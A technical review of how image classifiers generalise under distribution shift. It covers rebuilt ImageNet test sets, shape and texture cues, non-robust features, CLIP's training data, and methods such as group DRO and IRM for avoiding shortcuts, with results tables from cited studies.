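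## Image classifiers tested on new photographs, drawings and altered pictures

Researchers have mostly used ImageNet to study how classifiers of everyday photographs generalise. The version they use most, from a 2012 competition, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, such as "rocking chair", "payphone" and "drake". Many of the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid online workers checked that the pictures matched their labels. A classifier picks one of the 1,000 classes for each image, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. Many groups have trained networks on these images, so researchers can compare hundreds of networks on test sets that differ from ImageNet by a little or a lot.

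### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set equivalent to the original. They collected 10,000 images from the same website and a similar upload period, and gave online workers the same instructions. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

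| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The last row is a method from before convolutional networks took over. The others are convolutional networks.

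Chance can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Each additional point a network scored on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against overuse of the old test set as the cause. For almost a decade, researchers had chosen designs partly by their scores on the same images, which could have inflated those scores. But if that had caused the drop, the newest networks, which came out of the most rounds of such choices, should have gained little on the new images.

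Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of images must differ, although they had tried to make them match. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the networks recovered their original accuracies almost exactly. "Easy" here must mean easy for a network, because people did about equally well on both sets in earlier work cited by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The difference between the sets lowered the networks' accuracy by an amount that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field.

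### Corrupted images, unusual views and drawings

Other test sets contain deliberately altered pictures, such as ordinary test images damaged by computer. CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, has a version with 19 types of damage, including fog and random noise. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested 790 classifiers on the foggy images. Accuracy on the clean images predicted accuracy on the foggy ones almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.990, where 1 would be an exact linear fit.

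ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects against varied backgrounds, turned at odd angles and taken from unusual viewpoints. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. A network that Fang and colleagues trained on 464,000 ImageNet photographs scored 31.5% on ImageNet's own test images, 24.0% on the rebuilt set, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on the sketches. The network was weak even on ImageNet's own images because its training set was small, and stronger networks do much better on drawings. But most people who could recognise a photograph of a payphone would also recognise a decent drawing of one.

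### Shape and texture

A line drawing keeps an object's outline but loses most of its colour and surface pattern. Networks might do badly on drawings because they recognise objects mainly by their surfaces. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by shape, which in this example gives the answer "cat", while the networks favoured texture, which gives "elephant".

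*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this reading of the experiment. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture class. The repainting also carried over colours and bits of outline with the texture. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Even a flawless conflict test would measure only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two agree, and a network might depend heavily on the cue it did not follow in the test.

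Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on individual cues directly by removing one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall outline. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. A smoothing filter removed fine texture while keeping most edges, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

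| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small squares of an image preserves nearly all the texture, but it cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost three quarters. A network that needed only texture would probably have lost much less, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 depend mostly on local shape.

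The older finding still partly holds. Smoothing away the texture reduced the same network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%, so the network still relied on surface detail far more than people did. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, because one researcher may call a small fragment of outline local shape while another calls it texture. The cues are also hard to isolate, because shuffling creates artificial edges between squares and smoothing leaves some texture behind.

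The two ResNet-50 rows may matter more than the dispute, because they show that training the same network design differently raised the share of accuracy kept after the finer shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%. Some of this gain could come from modern training steps that resemble the shuffling, such as blanking out patches of a picture. Even so, the convolutional design does not determine which cue a network uses. The subject of the pictures also matters. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

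### Patterns that people cannot see

Besides shape, texture and colour, networks use patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, images altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations change patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions.

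They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

The feature is also *robust* if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most harmful small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

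A useful feature that fails this second condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards a network for any useful feature, robust or not.

To find out whether non-robust features alone could teach a network anything, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. They took a training image, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the image as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
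3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the new class at random, so what a person sees in the picture gave almost no information about the label. In the other, they gave every class a fixed replacement, so all dogs might be labelled "cat", for example, and all cats "bird".

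| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10%.

The fixed version is more convincing, although its scores are lower. A network that learned the visible content of those training images would call a real dog a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned largely from the invisible changes. The random version is slightly less conclusive because the alterations can also shift visible features a little towards the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found this effect to be small.

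Networks of other designs could also learn from these images, so the patterns are not specific to the network used to make the images. However, Ilyas and colleagues also mention a set of adversarial examples, constructed by another researcher, from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that training on the seemingly mislabelled images works, and calls the remaining cases "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular set of trained parameters.

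Non-robust features do predict the label in the training distribution, so relying on them is not an error there. They become shortcuts only when the network is required to withstand changes that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues also made a network less vulnerable to such changes without altering the training method, by training it on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. This is further evidence that much of the problem lies in the data.

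### Accuracy on the line

The nearly unchanged ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet set was one case of a wider pattern. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 classifiers, tested each on data from its training distribution and from a shifted source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of sources, the points fell close to a straight line. For 219 classifiers tested on ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, the linear fit had an R² of 0.996. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training images, lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind only moved a network along the line.

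This pattern creates a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a training method makes networks more robust. A method that improves accuracy in general will also improve it on shifted images, without narrowing the gap that one would expect at that level. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced *effective robustness*, the height of a network above the line that standard networks follow:

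effective robustness = shifted accuracy − accuracy that the line predicts.

For the rebuilt ImageNet set, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

in percentage points. Suppose an invented network scores 76% on the original set and 70% on the new one. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. PNASNet, from the earlier table, has a higher new accuracy of 72.2%, but the line predicts 71.8% for it, which leaves an effective robustness of only 0.4. PNASNet is the better classifier of new photographs, while the invented network loses less than its original score would lead one to expect.

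A line in plain percentages predicts accuracies that are too low for weak classifiers. It predicts 18.8% for the Fisher-vector method, which scored 24.1%, and it predicts a negative accuracy for any classifier that scored below about 18% on the original set. Miller and colleagues avoid this with a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A line drawn on probit axes through only AlexNet and PNASNet predicts about 25% for the Fisher-vector method, so the method's apparent robustness was an artefact of using plain percentages.

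A useless change can also raise effective robustness. If PNASNet answered at random on half the images, its accuracy would drop to about 41% on the original images and 36% on the shifted ones, and it would be more than five points above the probit line. A method therefore also needs to raise accuracy on the shifted images, a gain that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls relative robustness. Few of the paper's 204 models showed both kinds of gain, and none showed large gains in both.

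### Where the line breaks down

The line is an observed pattern, and Miller and colleagues found exceptions to it. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images broke the pattern, although fog did not. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which classifiers look for tumours. Classifiers there showed underspecification on a large scale, since those with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, to 95% at a new hospital.

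Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with many features unrelated to the label, can be enough to make higher in-distribution accuracy go with lower accuracy elsewhere.

Many researchers had taken the upward line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If the best networks owed their scores to shortcuts, they should do worse than others on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, object that an average can rise while accuracy on most of the images falls. An invented example with three networks shows how:

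| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted images, group 1 (three quarters) | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Shifted images, group 2 (one quarter) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All shifted images | 56.5% | 60.75% | 65% |

Networks with better in-distribution accuracy do worse on three quarters of the shifted images. Results on the other quarter vary so much more that they determine the direction of the average.

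Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a program that searches a test set unlike the training data for images on which networks that do better on familiar data do worse. In one experiment, they trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images from the fifth collection, the correlation between the networks' accuracy on those images and their accuracy on the first four collections was 0.86. The program found 55,000 of those images on which the correlation was −0.60.

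A program that searches for reversals will probably find some by chance, so the researchers selected the images using one group of networks and measured the correlation using another. Randomly selected images kept the positive correlation. The images that networks most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so the program had not simply collected difficult or mislabelled pictures. The selected images also shared some features. For instance, certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the selected X-rays than in the full set.

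The size of the hidden group varies a lot between data sets. In PACS, which tests networks on sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had 250 of 3,929 images. None of the data sets was ImageNet, so there may be no such group behind the near-perfect line for its rebuilt test set. The X-ray result still means that rising average accuracy is poor evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts. A hospital would also want to know the accuracy for the patients on whom the network does worst.

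### CLIP and its training images

For years, hardly any method raised a network far above the ImageNet line. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text, was a clear exception. It has one network for images and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers. Training makes an image's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a payphone" for every class and picks the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test set, but Fang and colleagues report that CLIP lost only 6. It also lost much less than earlier networks on several other shifted sets.

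CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. The number of images was an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that more data from the same source only moves a network along the line. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP.

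A CLIP network trained on a different collection, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. A second network trained first on the images alone, then on class labels that a simple word search had found in some of the captions. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with about the same effective robustness as the CLIP network. Both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. Changing the wording of the class descriptions or the type of loss function also made little difference to robustness.

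Fang and colleagues show experimentally that CLIP's robustness depends on which images it was trained on. They conclude that it comes almost entirely from the greater diversity of those images, but their experiments don't isolate diversity as the reason. A collection from the web might instead help because it contains pictures very similar to those in the tests.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this explanation using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found that LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on drawings with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% on drawings with a duplicate there.

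That correlation does not prove that the similar images caused the accuracy, since common kinds of drawing could also be easier to classify. To test whether they did, the researchers deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than that picture's closest ImageNet training image was. CLIP networks trained on the remaining images were only slightly less accurate on the corresponding tests, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

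But removing the training pictures nearest to the test pictures can leave others in the same style, and a drawing of a teapot can teach a network something about drawings in general even if no test picture shows a teapot. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train a program that separates natural photographs from *renditions*, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. Even by a strict criterion, at least 7.9% of a LAION subset of 200 million images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the set left over from the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million images.

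The 2024 team then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the program had classified with high confidence as natural photographs. This version did clearly worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's success with drawings had therefore come from training on drawings, although training on one type of image also helped somewhat with the other.

### A more general rule or a wider training distribution

CLIP kept most of its accuracy on drawings when it was trained without near-copies of the test images, which suggests that it had learned something that applies to new drawings in styles already present in its training data. It lost much more accuracy when it was trained without drawings. This suggests that sketches are mostly an in-distribution test for the original CLIP, whose broader training set included drawings, whereas they test OOD generalisation in a network trained on ImageNet.

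This changes what effective robustness means for CLIP. The line comes from networks trained on ImageNet, and a network's height above it has a clear meaning only if the shift is about equally large for all the networks compared. If a network's training data already include the shifted kind of image, a high position may show only that the shift was smaller for that network. The network is still useful to someone who needs a program to recognise drawings, but its position gives little indication of how it will handle a kind of picture that its training data lacked.

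Of the twelve networks that Burgert and colleagues tested on shuffled, smoothed and greyscale photographs in a fairly recent comparison, the CLIP network came closest to people overall. The comparison included none of the large multimodal models of 2026, so it doesn't show how they would rank. A high score on sketches would be hard to interpret for any model whose developer keeps the training images private, as OpenAI did with CLIP's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove the drawings from LAION and train again only because the dataset is public. Their experiment directly tests whether a network trained only on photographs has a rule for recognising objects that also works on drawings, and CLIP passed only in part.

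## Birds on unusual backgrounds, and training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

More varied training images made CLIP more robust, but researchers can't always collect them, so they have also looked for training methods that avoid shortcuts without changing the images. Many test their methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of images deliberately built to contain a shortcut.

### The Waterbirds data set

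Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, while the rest of each kind appear on the other background. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

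The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images and trained it further until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its average accuracy on an in-distribution test was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, was 60.0%. That group, waterbirds on land, barely affects the average because it makes up only 1.2% of the training distribution. On a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few training images showed blond men, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

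### Why gradient descent finds the shortcut first

Two invented features are enough to reproduce the problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and the true feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ has size 3 and agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, so it is 3y in those and −3y in the rest. The model computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign.

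Both weights start at zero, where each example moves them in proportion to ½·y·x. The average of y·x₁ is 1, and the average of y·x₂ is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. With a learning rate of 1, the first gradient step therefore sets the weights to (0.5, 1.35). If the shortcut agrees with the label, y·s is now 0.5 + 4.05 = 4.55. If it disagrees, y·s is 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so the model misclassifies every such example even though x₁ predicts the label perfectly.

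Further training corrects this, because the agreeing examples now have little loss and the other 5% mostly determine the next changes, which lower w₂ and raise w₁. From the 23rd step on, the model classifies all the training examples correctly.

The model still uses the shortcut, however. The *margin* is the smallest value of y·s among the training examples, and for weights of a fixed total length it is largest at w₂ = 0, where the model does not use the shortcut. Gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly, because w₂ settles near (ln 19)/6 = 0.49 while w₁ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps w₂ is about 8% of w₁, which is enough for the model to misclassify a new example with a disagreeing shortcut of size 15. After a million steps w₂ is still about 4% of w₁.

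Training on Waterbirds follows the same order. Sagawa and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the training images and 60.0% after 300. A strong penalty on large parameters, a standard protection against overfitting, lowered the latter figure to 21.3%. This may be because, as in the two-feature model, the penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where the best direction is still roughly that of the first step.

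The toy model doesn't explain why worst-group accuracy stopped at 60%. With only two weights, it can fit the disagreeing examples only by using the true feature. A network with millions of parameters can probably memorise 56 waterbirds by their incidental details instead. It would then reach perfect training accuracy without learning more about waterbirds in general.

If the shortcut agreed with the label in every training example, training would never correct the model's reliance on it. Each step would be proportional to (1, 3), and the model would always give the wrong sign to an example where the two disagree, because 1 − 9 is negative. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a version of this for linear models with any number of shortcuts.

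### Simple features and prominent features

The toy model relies on the shortcut because the shortcut is large. A model can also rely on a feature because using it takes a simpler rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two classes. They also made pictures with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label.

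Then they randomly shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test pictures, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, although networks can learn to tell cars from trucks when there is no digit to help. On artificial data, networks used only the simplest feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could give 100%, so in that case the preference reduces accuracy on the training distribution too. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

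Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between how well a feature predicts the label and its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each helped predict the label. When the researchers enlarged the circle, a network relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would, even when the square's colour was the better predictor. A background usually covers more of a picture than a bird does, so size may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

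Trained linear models had relatively little of this bias. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it stronger. The two-feature model is therefore a better guide to what a deep network learns first than to what it uses once trained.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for where in a network shortcuts arise. They trained two copies of a network, one on clean images and the other on images with a shortcut. The copies shared some layers, which only the clean images changed. By varying which layers were shared, they measured how much each part of the network contributed to the loss of accuracy. They tested four network designs on Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits and small photographs watermarked with a digit.

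No single part of the network accounted for the whole loss. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing features that would have been useful on clean images. The pattern varied a lot between data sets and network designs, so a repair aimed at particular layers in one case may not work in another.

### Failure without a spurious correlation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, found that networks can fail under a shift even when the training set has no spurious correlations. In their theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, the networks learned features unrelated to the label along with the predictive ones.

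Suppose that bright and dark backgrounds are equally common for both kinds of bird. A unit that responds to webbed feet may still learn to respond to brightness too. The effect of brightness averages out in training, but it can shift the unit's output in one direction if all the test pictures are bright.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to copy the internal activity of another network that generalised to the shifted data, but the copy still failed to generalise. Balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds would remove the known shortcut, but this work gives reason to doubt that balancing them would be enough for every new background.

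### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over the parameters: the largest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ,

where R₁ is the average training loss in group 1, and so on. In Waterbirds there are four groups. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues use gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

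1. Compute the loss on examples from a group.
2. Raise the group's weight by more if the loss is high, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the network's parameters by gradient descent, with the size of the change multiplied by the group's weight.

If the agreeing and disagreeing examples in the two-feature model each have a weight of one half, their effects on w₂ cancel, and the first step is proportional to (0.5, 0) instead of (0.5, 1.35).

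This objective alone helped less than one might expect, because a large network can fit all its training examples. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, training has little left to improve in the worst one. Group DRO did much better when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, using the same measures that had made ordinary training worse.

| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
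|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| One pass through the images | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

When a network can't fit every training image, ordinary training concentrates the errors in rare groups, because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups.

Much of the improvement comes from giving rare groups more influence, which is possible without group DRO. In a comparison with more careful tuning, sampling each group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss is expected, because the average reflects the training distribution, where the background helps identify the bird.

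The group labels needn't be perfect. On the celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Choosing the lipstick label still required someone to suspect that something like gender mattered.

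### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps the earlier layers as ordinary training left them and fits new weights for the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, this set has as many waterbirds on land as on water.

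Retraining the last layer can improve worst-group accuracy. The new weights can only recombine what the earlier layers already compute, so any improvement means that those layers computed useful information about the bird that the original last layer underused. A network with low worst-group accuracy may therefore have learned more about birds than its predictions show. Some of this information may come from earlier training, since networks tested on Waterbirds often start from parameters trained on other photographs, as Sagawa and colleagues' did.

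In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data as well. They found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest this may be because a new last layer can't recover features that earlier layers have lost.

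### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need someone to identify the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed finding it by comparing several sources of training data, which they call *environments*. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, but the link between cows and their shape presumably doesn't, so a method that keeps only stable links should ignore the grass.

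Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. This is hard to compute, so the researchers use an approximation. They multiply the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ · (slope of Rₑ with respect to w, at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If making the output slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the network pays a penalty. The number λ sets the size of that penalty.

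The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition could give only 75% accuracy. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

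A rule based on colour should give odds of 4 to 1 in the first training environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single level of confidence is best in both. A rule based on the digit should give odds of 3 to 1 in every environment, so it incurs no penalty.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
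| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy a lot. Its test accuracy came close to that of the network trained without colour, even though IRM's training data did not identify colour as the problem. Group DRO could not have done the same with the two environments as its groups, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both environments, and therefore in any weighted mixture of them. It would have needed groups defined by colour and label together.

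IRM's success depends heavily on which training environments are available. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a linear setting in which the misleading features vary along d independent dimensions. IRM finds the right rule if it has more than d environments, and otherwise relies on misleading features. If backgrounds varied in 10 independent ways, for example, it would need at least 11 environments. For non-linear models, the paper shows that IRM fails unless the training environments nearly cover the possible ones, and even then it has little advantage over ordinary training.

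*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical approximation to IRM failed most visibly on versions of the digit task in which colour had the stable link to the label. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a different set of coloured digits, with two ways of defining the environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either definition, while removing the colour worked perfectly.

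### DomainBed and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, later built DomainBed, a collection of seven data sets and many training methods for comparison under equal conditions. Each data set contains several sources, and a network trains on all but one and is tested on the one left out. The sources in PACS, for instance, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports that carefully tuned ordinary training did better than all previously published results, and that no special method beat it by a significant margin under equal conditions.

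*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces the project's figures for six of the seven data sets:

| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 83.5% | 70.6% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 84.4% | 70.1% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 86.2% | 71.8% |

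CORAL makes the statistics of a network's internal activity similar across the training sources. Group DRO treats each source as a group here, so this doesn't test how well it works with groups such as "waterbirds on land".

The scores for the coloured digits are surprising given IRM's earlier success. Each is an average over tests that left out each environment in turn, but a network that ignored colour should have scored around 70% in every test, well above 52.0%. The likely cause is how settings such as λ were chosen. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments will usually select a network that uses colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the way of choosing settings mattered across several data sets and methods, although none of the ways they tried gave any method a significant lead.

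Both special methods and ordinary training have improved since 2020. *ERM++* (2023) describes a better-tuned version of ordinary training that outperformed the special methods of its time on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives PACS scores of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM, 83.5% for CORAL, and 85.5% and 86.4% for two newer methods, Fishr and SAGM. But DomainBed's own figure for ordinary training was also 85.5%, so the choice of baseline could account for most of the apparent progress.

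The averages also don't show trade-offs. In the 2026 comparison, a method called DynMoE was more accurate than ordinary training on paintings, cartoons and photographs, but less accurate on sketches (71.7% against 77.1%).

### Where the extra information comes from

These methods need extra information because the training data don't show which feature will stop predicting the label in new data, just as the hospital records didn't show which of the two worlds had produced them. The Waterbirds training set would look the same if someone had wanted to classify backgrounds and had mislabelled 5% of them. When the coloured digits are pooled into one set, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, matching 85% of the labels compared with 75%.

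Group labels directly provide information about which feature is the shortcut, and so does the balanced set used for last-layer retraining. IRM gets this information from the division of the data into environments, together with the causal assumption that whatever stays stable across them will stay stable elsewhere. Shuffling the environments together would remove that information. Even ordinary training in the Waterbirds comparison used some information of this kind, because Sagawa and colleagues chose its settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds.

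Newer methods try to work without such labels. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, point out that group-based methods usually need some training examples in which the shortcut is misleading, and that collections of medical images may have none. Their method represents each image as a list of separate numbers and, during training, adds the most noise to those most strongly correlated with the label, so that the classifier learns to depend on them less. They report excellent results on standard tests, but the method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than true features do. That assumption is false in the two-feature model, where the true feature has a correlation of 1 with the label and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9.

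Alavi's method edits the images instead, for example by replacing backgrounds, and trains the network to give the same answer for the original and edited versions. The extra information is a judgement about which edits leave the label unchanged. When Alavi supplied a library of the exact edits relevant to each test, the method used the network's mistakes to choose the right ones, and on Waterbirds it beat methods that use group labels. When other AI models produced the edits, the method improved on ordinary training in five of six tests but did worse than with exact edits.

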